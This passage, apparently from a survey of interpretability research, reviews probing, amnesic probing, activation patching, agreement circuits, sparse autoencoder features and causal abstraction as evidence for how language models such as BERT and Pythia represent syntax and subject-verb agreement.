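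The study infers from this last result that probes should perform better on nonsense than on long or deep links. The Jabberwocky test used a different manipulation, which may explain why its result seems to conflict with this inference. An unexpected English word still has its usual meaning and part of speech, both of which a pseudoword lacks.

The probes also fail on sentences similar to the running example. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", they tend to link the verb to both nouns. The problem is somewhat smaller with BERT because it reads in both directions. The probes make more errors when the two nouns have the same grammatical number, whereas people make attraction errors when the nouns differ in number. This is probably because the verb's form helps the probes identify the subject. If so, the trees they return depend partly on agreement, and using those trees to explain agreement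 would be circular.

### Whose tree the probe finds

The running sentence's tree follows Universal Dependencies (UD). A variant called Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) makes function words such as prepositions and auxiliaries the heads, which changes the analysis of "to the cabinet":

```
UD                          SUD

rust                        rust
└── keys                    └── keys
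    ├── The                     ├── The
    └── cabinet                 └── to
        ├── to                      └── cabinet
        └── the                         └── the
```

Ignoring direction, the two trees share four of their five links. A model whose activations matched the SUD tree perfectly would therefore get a UUAS of 80% against the UD tree, about what BERT scores on real text. Some of a probe's apparent errors could reflect a different but equally defensible analysis.

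Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, trained structural probes on both kinds of tree in 13 languages. They used one multilingual BERT for all the languages and a separate ELMo for each. They combined the distance and depth probes to produce directed trees, then measured the percentage of words attached to the correct head.

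On average, UD trees were easier to recover than SUD trees. In BERT the advantage was 3 points at layer 7 and 4 points for a weighted average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese it exceeded 10 points. SUD trees tended to be easier to recover in Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, mostly in BERT's first and last layers, where the probes recover less of either tree.

The shape of the trees explains much of this pattern. A tree's height is the number of links from the root to the deepest word. The running example has a height of 3 in UD and 4 in SUD, and the average across the 13 collections of parsed sentences is 4.2 in UD and 5.9 in SUD. The probe's advantage for UD was larger in languages whose trees gained more height in SUD, with a correlation of 0.82. Finnish, Basque and Turkish often use word endings where English uses prepositions, so their trees differ little between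 the two schemes.

To check whether SUD trees are harder to learn, Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers on each scheme, adjusting BERT's weights in the process. The parsers attached 89.9% of words correctly in UD and 89.6% in SUD, which was not a statistically significant difference. So the gap appears when a linear probe is trained on a fixed model, and mostly disappears when the model's weights can change.

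I doubt that a result like this could decide between two grammars. Probes lose accuracy on deep links in general, so they may score higher on whichever scheme has flatter trees, regardless of what the model encodes. The two schemes also carry much the same information, since a program can convert UD trees into SUD trees. A model that encodes one tree therefore encodes most of the other, in a less convenient form.

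UD puts content words at the top of its trees to keep the trees of different languages parallel, and a better fit to BERT's activations is not evidence for or against that choice. Kulmizev and Nivre conclude more modestly that findings from such probes hold only if the chosen trees describe the syntax correctly.

An intervention might do better if the schemes predicted different outcomes. In SUD, "cabinet" depends on "to", so an edit that attached "to" to another head should move "cabinet" with it. In UD, moving "cabinet" should move "to" with it. The experiment would be hard to run cleanly, but it would at least test something the model does.

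### Removing information from the activations

Even a probe that perfectly recovered an undisputed syntax tree would show only that the information is available, not that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's representations and checking whether word prediction got worse.

They begin with a linear classifier that predicts the property, say whether a word is a noun. In the simplest case it relies on one direction, a vector w of length 1. They remove that direction from every activation h:

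h′ = h − (w·h)w

The new activation h′ has no component along w, so this classifier can no longer use it to predict the property. Other directions may still carry information about the property, so the researchers train a new classifier on h′, remove its direction, and repeat until no linear classifier does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then run the altered activations through the rest of the model. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

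The following results are for the last layer of BERT-base, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Here the word to be predicted is visible in the input, so BERT gets 94% right before any removal.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct afterwards (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
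| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT clearly uses parts of speech. Removing the coarse part-of-speech categories lowers its accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowers it by about 4. In a second experiment, where BERT had to fill in hidden words, removing the coarse categories lowered its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Where it had predicted "and" or "of", it now produced words such as "rotate" or "say".

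A probe also easily finds where a phrase starts and ends, yet removing this information from the last layer does not make BERT's predictions worse. BERT may use it earlier, since removing it mattered most around layers 5 to 7 when the model had to fill in hidden words. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property mattered, though six is a small sample.

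The evidence that dependency labels are important for predicting words is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest. Removing the labels meant removing 738 of 768 dimensions, which destroys nearly all the information. With hidden words, the random control left the same accuracy as the targeted removal, 4.67%. When the researchers gave the missing labels back and retrained the output layer, accuracy returned to 97% for coarse parts of speech but only to 74% for dependency labels, so the procedure had removed other information too. It also works only on linear information, so a property can survive in a form that the classifiers miss.

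### Editing the activations to change the syntax

Changing a property is more informative than deleting it, because grammar then predicts a particular new output and not just a worse one. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) did this in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, using sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The blank is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so the verb should be "is", to agree with "skater". If BERT wrongly treated the blank as inside the clause, the verb should be "are", to agree with "officers".

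They found eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside, using the same repeated classifiers as amnesic probing. Let hᴺ be the part of the blank's activation h that is left after removing all eight. With each direction w pointing towards "inside", the two edited versions are

h⁺ = hᴺ + α Σ |w·h| w  (inside)

h⁻ = hᴺ − α Σ |w·h| w  (outside)

The sums run over the eight directions, and α, which was 4 in the main experiments, sets the strength of the edit. After the edit, every classifier gives the chosen answer, and the rest of the activation is unchanged. The sentences used to find the directions had only past-tense verbs, which in English have the same form after "skater" and "skaters", so the directions are unlikely to encode grammatical number itself.

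Ravfogel and colleagues ran the test on BERT models of several sizes and measured the probability of the wrong choice between "is" and "are". The "inside" edit should raise this probability and the "outside" edit should lower it. Every layer encoded the clause boundary, but only edits to the middle layers had these effects. A probe alone would not have shown this difference between layers.

In BERT-base, directions learned from one kind of relative clause, such as "the conspiracy that the employee welcomed", also affected agreement in sentences with other kinds, such as "the employee that welcomed the conspiracy". This looks like a general category of relative clause, as a grammar would have, but it is a single yes-or-no property, not a tree. Multiplying by α = 4 may also produce activations that no ordinary sentence would, though the researchers report similar trends with other values of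 α.

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) edited whole trees, using sentences with two correct analyses, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The blank should be "were" if she saw both of them falling, but "was" if "and" joins two clauses and only the dog was falling. To impose one analysis, they kept the probe fixed and adjusted BERT's activations in small steps until the probe's output was close to the desired tree. They then ran the rest of BERT on the edited activations and compared the probabilities of singular and plural verbs.

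Standard BERT's predictions shifted towards the verb that fitted the imposed tree when Tucker and colleagues used probes for tree distance, but not when they used the depth probe. They also tested a version of BERT trained further to answer questions, with examples such as "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", followed by "Who was desperate?". Probes recovered trees from this model with high accuracy too, but imposing a different tree did not change its answers in the way grammar predicts.

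This is evidence that standard BERT uses something like the distances that structural probes measure. It falls short of the proof that Vigneaux and colleagues find lacking, partly because the adjustment can change anything in the activations that brings the probe closer to its target, and some of those changes could affect the verb through something other than those distances. The result for the question-answering model is easier to interpret, because it shows that a model can contain trees that a probe can recover and not rely on them for its task.

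### Whether better probe scores go with better grammar

If models use the trees that probes recover to choose words, one might expect models with clearer trees to make fewer grammatical errors. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on each model and measured its grammatical behaviour with BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. The BLiMP score was how often the model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability.

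The structural probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in overall accuracy between models, which was not statistically significant. Neither of the other two probes did better. For subject-verb agreement and filler–gap dependencies, where one would most expect trees to matter, there was no relationship between probe scores and accuracy. Scores on two of the probes did predict how well models match words like "himself" to the noun they refer to. But Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe on similarity of meaning between words with the same part of speech, and its score predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so a single correlation may mean little.

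Agarwal and colleagues compared the models without intervening on them, so their result does not settle what happens inside any one model. All 32 might use trees to choose verbs and differ in their errors for other reasons, such as how well they know particular words. Still, the result makes it unwise to rank models' grammatical knowledge by their probe scores.

They also looked at individual sentences in four difficult sets of minimal pairs, two on agreement and two on filler–gap dependencies. For each set, they identified the link that should decide the answer, such as the one between subject and verb. They then checked whether the probe found that link when the model chose correctly and missed it when the model chose wrongly. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models, about as often as two unrelated coin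 tosses match. Either the models were not using these links or the probe was misreading them, as it often does when another noun stands next to the verb.

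## Circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that accounts for most of one behaviour. Researchers look for one by starting from the verb the model predicts and working back to the components that produced the prediction. Probing instead starts from a syntax tree and doesn't establish whether the model uses it.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) divides agreement into three steps. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model has to register that the subject is plural, carry that information from "keys" to "cabinet", which only attention heads can do, and make plural verbs more likely than singular ones as the next word.

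### Ablation, patching and two percentages

To find out whether a component takes part in agreement, researchers intervene on it, using minimal pairs that differ in the number of the subject. Call "The key to the cabinet" the base and "The keys to the cabinet" the source. Yao and colleagues measure the preference with the agreement gap, averaged over many such pairs:

G = average of log [ p(verb that fits the base) / p(verb that fits the source) ]

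For this pair, the ratio is p("is") / p("are"). Gᵇ is the gap on the base input, and Gˢ is the gap on the source input. A model that gets agreement right has a positive Gᵇ and a negative Gˢ.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. In mean ablation, the researcher replaces the component's activation with its average over many sentences, half of them with plural subjects. The component then says nothing about this particular subject, but its output stays close to normal. The necessity of a component C is the share of the gap that disappears:

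Nec(C) = (Gᵇ − G with C ablated) / Gᵇ

Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, supplies the wrong information instead of none. The researcher runs the model on the source, saves C's activation, then runs the model on the base and inserts the saved activation in the same place. Sufficiency compares the effect with that of changing the subject itself:

Suff(C) = (Gᵇ − G with C patched) / (Gᵇ − Gˢ)

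Suppose a model gives "is" eight times the probability of "are" after the base, and the reverse after the source. The gaps in log₂ probability are then 3 and −3. Ablating one head leaves "is" only twice as likely as "are", a gap of 1, so the head's necessity is (3 − 1) / 3, or 67%. Patching the same head makes "are" four times as likely as "is", a gap of −2, so its sufficiency is (3 + 2) / 6, or 83%.

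A sufficiency of 50% can mislead, because it means only that the two verb forms are equally likely. Necessity can also mislead when two heads carry the same information and either is enough alone. Ablating just one of them changes little, so both look unnecessary.

### Earlier findings in GPT-2, BERT and Gemma

Yair Lakretz and colleagues found units that store grammatical number in a recurrent network, an older kind of model. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) then studied transformers in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, patching one coordinate of a layer's activations at a time. In GPT-2, when the verb directly followed the subject, as in "The athlete confuses", the effects of the most influential coordinates grew towards the top layers. When anything separated the two, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the bottom and in the upper-middle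 layers, then fell to zero. With random weights there was almost no effect in any layer, so the model must have learned these patterns in training.

Finlayson and colleagues infer that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms, whereas a grammar has one rule. There may be a simpler explanation. In "The athlete", the subject is the last word, so the model predicts the verb from the subject's own vector and doesn't need to move information about the subject from an earlier word.

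Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, reversed BERT's encoding of subject number. They trained linear classifiers repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, to find eight directions that separate singular from plural subjects. Amnesic probing subtracts an activation's component along each direction once, but they subtracted it α times. Setting α = 2 gives the activation's mirror image. The main results use α = 5, which puts the activation four times as far out on the opposite side, so the edit is stronger than a change of subject would be. BERT chose the correct verb form 91.7% of the time before the edit and the incorrect form 84.6% of the time after every word position was edited at layer 8. The directions seem to be specific to number, since editing them at words other than nouns and verbs did not make BERT worse at predicting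 those words. Results were similar for 25 versions of BERT that started from different random weights.

Where the model represents the subject's number depends on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular, and editing the lower layers at that word alone reversed the number of the predicted verb. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", "admires" also shows that the subject is singular, and editing "author" alone had no effect. By the last layer, the information is at the position of the missing verb ("is" in these examples).

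Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found that a single attention head in Google's Gemma 2B carries the subject's number to the last word before the verb. The output of this head, L13H7 (head 7 of layer 13), varies mainly along one direction at that word, with singular subjects towards one end and plural subjects towards the other. Neuron 2069 in the same layer responds to this signal, promoting plural verb forms when its value is positive and singular forms when it is negative. The same head matters most in Spanish, and adding the direction found in English to its output turned Spanish singular verbs into plural ones. Two other Gemma models each have a head with the same role in a different place.

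### Circuits built from sparse features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to read. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used sparse autoencoders to get more readable parts. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

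Each feature is a direction vᵢ, and fᵢ measures how active it is. The vector b is the same for every input, and ε is what the features don't capture. Training penalises the size of ε and the sum of the fᵢ, so most features are inactive for any given word.

Marks and colleagues trained such dictionaries throughout Pythia-70M, a very small model, with 64 features for every number in the activation. Patching each feature separately would take too long, so they estimated each feature's effect. They calculated how fast the verb preference changes as the feature changes, and multiplied this by the difference in the feature's value between the singular and plural sentences. The circuit consists of the features with the largest estimated effects and any influential remainders ε.

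To test a circuit, they ablated everything outside it and measured how much of the verb preference remained, which they call faithfulness. Fewer than 100 features and remainders accounted for most of the preference, whereas it took about 1,500 single coordinates to account for half. They scored only layer 2 and above, because the lower layers mostly deal with particular words. Machine-learning researchers rated the features in one agreement circuit at 62 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 30 for coordinates chosen in the same way.

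They then annotated a smaller circuit by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the main verb comes next. The circuit has two routes. In the first, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs in general. In the second, features that mark the boundaries of relative clauses and prepositional phrases help move this information to the end of the clause. A person can read this circuit of 86 parts, but its faithfulness is only 0.21, which means it explains about a fifth of the behaviour.

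The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars", shares over 85% of its features with the one for relative clauses. A grammar also treats the two cases alike, because the verb agrees with the whole noun phrase whatever modifies the noun. The circuits compared are small and contain only the strongest features, so the weaker ones may overlap less. Both circuits overlap less with those for adjacent subjects and verbs than with each other, as Finlayson and colleagues' results would suggest.

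Other kinds of agreement seem to share parts too. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences from BLiMP in seven models. For each set of minimal pairs, they selected the 1% of residual-stream coordinates that differed most in size between the two versions. Two sets on subject-verb agreement shared 40% of these coordinates on average, and two sets on determiner-noun agreement ("this key", "these keys") shared 69%. The coordinates for subject-verb, determiner-noun and pronoun agreement also overlapped. Setting the selected coordinates to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, against 1.7 for random ones, but the effect ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model. The activations came from the last word of complete sentences, so some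 of these coordinates may respond to an agreement error after it has happened and play no part in choosing verbs.

### How far to trust the features

If sparse features are the parts from which a model builds its grammar, training the autoencoder again should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart in the other autoencoder pointed in a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). Two autoencoders shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

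These figures probably overstate the problem for the agreement circuits. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with the kind of penalty Marks and colleagues used were more consistent than the newer type that produced the 30% and 42% figures. Smaller dictionaries were also more consistent.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that most features reappeared either in nearly every run (stable features) or in almost none (unstable features). Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to spelling and punctuation, while stable ones more often corresponded to phrases, constructions and syntactic roles.

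As a group, the unstable features from different runs also covered much the same subspace of the activations, though the autoencoders had divided it along different axes. A linguist who wanted a claim that survived retraining could therefore make it about the subspace instead of a numbered feature. Neither study of random seeds addresses whether the features in agreement circuits are among the stable ones.

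A feature can also be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights, which had learned no English. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and the feature was scored by how well the description predicted where it was active. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones. But the random models' features mostly responded to one or a few particular words, and they did not become more abstract in higher layers, as the trained models' features did.

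This result weakens the argument from readability more than the argument from intervention. A model with random weights has no verb agreement for a feature to influence. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random weights in the smallest models, including Pythia-70M, which Marks and colleagues studied. The labels that Marks and colleagues gave their features still need support from interventions.

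### Eighteen neurons and one head in Pythia-1B

Yao and colleagues returned to studying neurons, partly because Aryaman Arora and colleagues had recently shown that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of sparse features. They studied Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 8,192 neurons. They used sentence beginnings of the form "The guard near the doctors", with the nouns singular or plural, taking 400 pairs to find the circuit and 192 others to evaluate it.

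They first estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the agreement gap. They added a few neurons by hand, some of which they had found with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns the direction in the activations that acts as a given variable. They then removed three of the resulting 21 neurons because these made little difference. The remaining 18, together with one attention head, form the circuit:

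- Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, register the number. They are active for plural nouns and close to zero for singular nouns and for words that are not nouns, so in these neurons "singular" is just the absence of a plural signal.
- The head L13H7 carries the number to the last word before the verb. It has the same label as the head in Gemma 2B, but the two are different heads in different models, and the matching numbers are a coincidence.
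- Eight neurons at the last word, in layers 14 and 15, affect the choice of verb. Three of them promote the correct form. The other five work against it.

In the intact model, the agreement gap is 3.48 in natural logarithms, so the correct verb form is typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. Ablating the circuit reduces the gap to 0.76, which leaves the correct form about twice as likely and gives a necessity of 78%. Patching the circuit from the other sentence moves the gap to −2.29, which makes the wrong form about ten times as likely as the correct one and gives a sufficiency of 83%.

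Yao and colleagues also intervened on the same head and all the neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons as in the circuit. Necessity rose only to 83% and sufficiency to 88%. When they left the circuit alone and patched the other neurons instead, the gap hardly changed. So the circuit captures nearly all the agreement information on this route through the model, though the model has other routes.

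The head's output is a list of 256 numbers, but agreement depends on very little of it. With DAS, Yao and colleagues found one direction in this output that has the same effect as the whole head:

| Part of the head's output | Necessity (%) | Sufficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 dimensions | 67 | 68 |
| The one direction | 71 | 71 |
| The other 255 dimensions | −5 | −3 |

The negative values mean that intervening on the rest of the output slightly increased the model's confidence in the correct verb. Gemma's head also writes number mainly along one direction, so this pattern may be common. It is not very surprising, since English verbs distinguish only singular and plural, and one direction is enough to separate two values.

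### New sentences and failures

The circuit came from sentences with a prepositional phrase. Yao and colleagues tested it on three other patterns and on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, for which they wrote versions with the opposite number by hand:

| Test sentences | Example | Necessity (%) | Sufficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78 | 83 |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86 | 89 |
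| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76 | 80 |
| Nothing between subject and verb | The guard | 67 | 78 |
| Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73 | 82 |

The relative clauses are a fair test because their past-tense verbs, unlike "admires" in the BERT case, don't reveal the number of the subject. The circuit also worked for 13 new subjects (82% sufficiency) and for 36 new verbs (85%). Adding adjectives, opening phrases such as "At the office", or a longer phrase after the preposition made little difference.

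The head's activations can also be transferred between constructions. When Yao and colleagues took them from sentences with a relative clause and inserted them into sentences with a prepositional phrase, sufficiency was at least 95%. Activations from simple beginnings such as "The guard" worked much less well in longer sentences. Their sufficiency was 53% to 59%, hardly more than enough to make the two verb forms equally likely. In the simple sentences, the head reads from and writes to the same word, so its output there may differ from what it writes in longer ones.

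The circuit fails most clearly when an adverb comes before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Patching the circuit then has a sufficiency of only 42%. The gap falls from 3.70 to 0.56, so on average the model still prefers the original verb. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the last word may work only directly after a noun phrase. In a grammar, "often" doesn't affect agreement, and the intact model's gap is no smaller with the adverb than without. Other components must therefore handle agreement in these sentences, and a rule written from the 18 neurons alone would cover less of English than the model does.

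### How the model picks out the subject

The ten neurons at the subject seem to amplify the number and pass it on. Something must first detect that "guards" is plural, and Yao and colleagues think this may happen in the neurons of layer 0. Ablating all of these at the subject made the model much worse at predicting the verb, while ablating those of layer 5 did almost no harm. But Yao and colleagues left layer 0 out of the circuit because it may well supply much of the model's information about a word, in which case ablating it would spoil the prediction even if number came from elsewhere.

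A larger gap is that the circuit doesn't explain how the head selects the subject rather than the attractor. In "The guard near the doctors", the neurons that respond to plural nouns should respond to "doctors" as well. Yao and colleagues identified these neurons by testing nouns after "The", without a larger sentence. The neurons detect plural nouns whether or not they are subjects, so the head has to take the number from "guard" and not from "doctors". Yao and colleagues found much of what the head copies, but their circuit includes only the head's output and not the calculation that makes the attention weight A large for the subject and small for the attractor.

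Patching between their sentence pairs could not easily reveal this, because the two sentences of a pair differ only in the number of the subject, and the attractor stays the same. An experiment could instead change "doctors" to "doctor", keep "guard", and look for whatever stops the change from affecting the verb. Marks and colleagues' boundary features might be part of the answer, because they mark where the subject's modifier begins. No such component appears among the 18 neurons.

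The researchers also knew that the subject was the second word in their basic pattern, and they chose to look for neurons at that position. In a grammar, rules determine which noun phrase is the subject. The circuit as written down leaves out this step, although identifying the subject is the part of agreement that depends on syntax.

L13H7 also receives information by a route that the circuit leaves out. By the end of training, patching only what the head reads directly from the subject has a sufficiency of 38%, and patching only what it reads from the preposition has a sufficiency of 18%. Some information about whether "guard" is singular or plural must therefore pass to "near" before the head reads it. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also found that in Gemma 2B, "that" and the verb after it pick up information about the subject. It is unclear why a preposition holds the number of the noun before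 it. It is also unclear why Pythia-1B keeps five neurons that oppose the correct verb. Ablating them widens the agreement gap by about a quarter.

### Changes during training

The developers of the Pythia models saved copies throughout training, so Yao and colleagues could look for the circuit at earlier stages. Pythia-1B's training ran for 143,000 steps. Up to step 512, the model gave singular verbs higher probability regardless of the subject. By step 2,000 it got 99.0% of the sentence pairs right, but by the end of training this had fallen to 94.8%.

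The table shows what happened inside the model in the meantime. The second column is an estimate of how many subject neurons it takes to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. The other columns give the lower of the two scores for each of the three main heads.

| Training step | Subject neurons | L15H7 (%) | L15H2 (%) | L13H7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49 | 31 | under 4 |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51 | 24 | 12 |
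| 8,000 | 42 | 43 | 18 | 22 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25 | 15 | 41 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9 | 14 | 55 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4 | 14 | 67 |

Early in training, the neurons influenced the verb mostly through attention head L15H7. By the end, they did so mostly through L13H7, which had been unimportant earlier, and L15H7 contributed almost nothing. Many of the neurons stayed the same. All 21 that mattered at step 18,000 had been in the larger set at step 8,000, and 18 were still in the set at the end.

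Yao and colleagues repeated the analysis on a smaller model, Pythia-410M, using ten training runs with different random seeds. All ten learned agreement by step 2,000, with a median accuracy of 96.9%. Every run had fewer important subject neurons at the end of training than at step 2,000, and in one run the number fell from 462 to 6. Six runs had a different leading head at the end than at step 2,000, and none kept the same top three. The final leading head was different in every run, and these heads were spread over layers 16 to 23.

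Two of these runs had sudden setbacks in training. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects and had to relearn it. Seed 3 kept the ability but came to use different neurons, and none of the 12 subject neurons that mattered at step 50,000 was among the 30 that mattered at the end.

### What stays the same

A theory of English can't depend on attention head L13H7, because such a theory would have been wrong about Pythia-1B at step 5,000 and would be wrong about all ten runs of the smaller model. Seed 3 is the hardest case for anyone who hopes to read a grammar from individual neurons, because the model continued to make verbs agree with their subjects while using an entirely different set of neurons.

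A natural reply is to describe the mechanism more abstractly. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier study of Pythia models by Curt Tigges and colleagues, which found that the algorithm stayed the same during training while the components carrying it out changed. Linguists already describe human language this way. A grammar of English does not mention neurons, and nobody expects two speakers to store a noun's number in the same brain cells.

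However, the description that holds up best, "register the number, carry it, favour a verb form", follows almost entirely from the task. A transformer that reads from left to right could hardly solve it otherwise when other words separate the subject from the verb. We therefore learn little about English from finding the same three steps in every run. We would learn more from more specific findings if they also proved stable. One is that agreement across prepositional phrases and across relative clauses uses the same features, which Marks and colleagues reported for a single model. Another is that singular is the absence of a plural signal, but Yao and colleagues described the plural detectors only in Pythia-1B.

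Pythia-1B's behaviour also changed slightly. It was about four percentage points less accurate at the end of training than at step 2,000, and its remaining errors were all in sentences where the second noun differed in number from the subject. If the early circuit handled these attractors better than the late one, the two would make different predictions about such sentences, and a linguist would have reason to distinguish them. Yao and colleagues did not test whether the change of head caused the new errors. An experiment could test this directly by blocking one head at a time in the saved copies and comparing their accuracy on sentences with attractors.

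## Causal abstraction as a test of whether a network carries out a stated rule

The description "register the number, carry it, favour a verb form" fits almost any network that makes verbs agree across intervening words. A more informative description would state exactly what the network computes along the way. Causal abstraction is a way to test such a description. A researcher writes the rule as a small program with named variables, decides which part of the network should hold each variable, and makes the same change to the program and the network. If the network carries out the rule, the two outputs should match.

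### Two rules that choose the same verbs

Consider two rules for sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet rust":

```
Rule A   N    = number of the subject
         verb = N

Rule B   M    = "same" if the two nouns have the same number,
                otherwise "different"
         verb = number of the second noun if M is "same",
                otherwise the opposite number
```

A linguist would write something like rule A. Rule B is less direct, but it also gives the correct verb for every combination of singular and plural nouns, so testing a network on ordinary sentences cannot show which rule it follows.

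An interchange intervention can, because the rules compute different variables. Run a rule on a source sentence and note the value of its variable. Then run the rule on a base sentence, replacing the variable with the value from the source. For the base "The key to the cabinets", the rules predict these verbs:

| Source sentence | Rule A (swap N) | Rule B (swap M) |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinets | rust | rust |
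| The keys to the cabinet | rust | rusts |
| The key to the cabinet | rusts | rust |

In the second source, M is "different" because "keys" is plural and "cabinet" is singular. The second noun of the base is plural, so rule B gives the opposite, a singular verb. Rule A uses the number of the source's subject, "keys", so it gives a plural verb.

The network has no part labelled N or M. The researcher therefore needs an alignment map, a function that says which part of the network plays the role of which variable. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, set out the procedure: write the rule as a causal model, search for an alignment, and test it by swapping activations between inputs. The rule is an abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention,

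τ(network after the intervention, run on x) = rule after τ(the intervention), run on τ(x)

where τ translates states of the network into values of the rule's variables. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then changing the rule. Trained networks rarely meet this standard perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network's output is the one the rule predicts.

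The networks in that paper had a harder task than agreement. They had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The causal model was a tree that compares matching words and phrases and combines the results. BERT judged 88.5% of the test pairs correctly, and an older recurrent network 46.3%. Geiger and colleagues swapped activations among 1,000 examples and looked for the largest group in which every swap had the effect the tree predicted. BERT had a sizeable group for almost every node of the tree, while the recurrent network's groups were much smaller. So BERT followed the tree on part of the data, which isn't enough to say that it carries out the rule.

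Probes trained on the same activations detected the relation between the two object nouns, including any adjectives (here just "bread" and "bread"), at nearly every location tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) have since turned the idea into a general theory, which also covers neurons that serve several purposes and rules that fit only approximately.

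### Swapping a single direction

The early studies aligned each variable with its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can miss a rule that the network follows. Their example is a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. The values of its two hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the network answers "true" if these two values add up to more than 1.8.

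The base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Under the rule, copying the first input from the source should produce "true". Copying the first hidden unit instead gives a sum of about 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". But if the researcher rotates both sets of hidden values back by 20 degrees, copies the first coordinate from the source and rotates the result forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true". The network follows the rule, but along axes that don't line up with its neurons.

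Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such axes automatically. In the simplest case the variable lies along one direction, a vector a of length 1. If b is the activation from the base sentence and s the activation from the source, the swap is

new b = b + (s·a − b·a)a

The dot product b·a measures how far b extends along a. The formula removes that amount and puts in the source's amount. Suppose that b = (3, 1), s = (−1, −2) and a = (0.6, 0.8). Then

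- b·a = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6
- s·a = −0.6 − 1.6 = −2.2
- new b = (3, 1) − 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.12, −2.84)

The new activation has a component of −2.2 along a, the same as the source. Its component along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to a, is 1.8, the same as for the old b. If singular subjects had positive values along a and plural subjects had negative ones, the swap would have made the subject plural without changing anything else about the base sentence.

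DAS starts with a random direction for a and adjusts it, keeping the network's weights fixed, so that after the swap the network gives a high probability to the output that the rule predicts. Researchers can also use a linear probe's direction in the same formula, but the probe is trained to predict a label, regardless of what the network does next. When a variable needs more than one dimension, DAS learns a rotation of the whole activation and swaps several coordinates at once.

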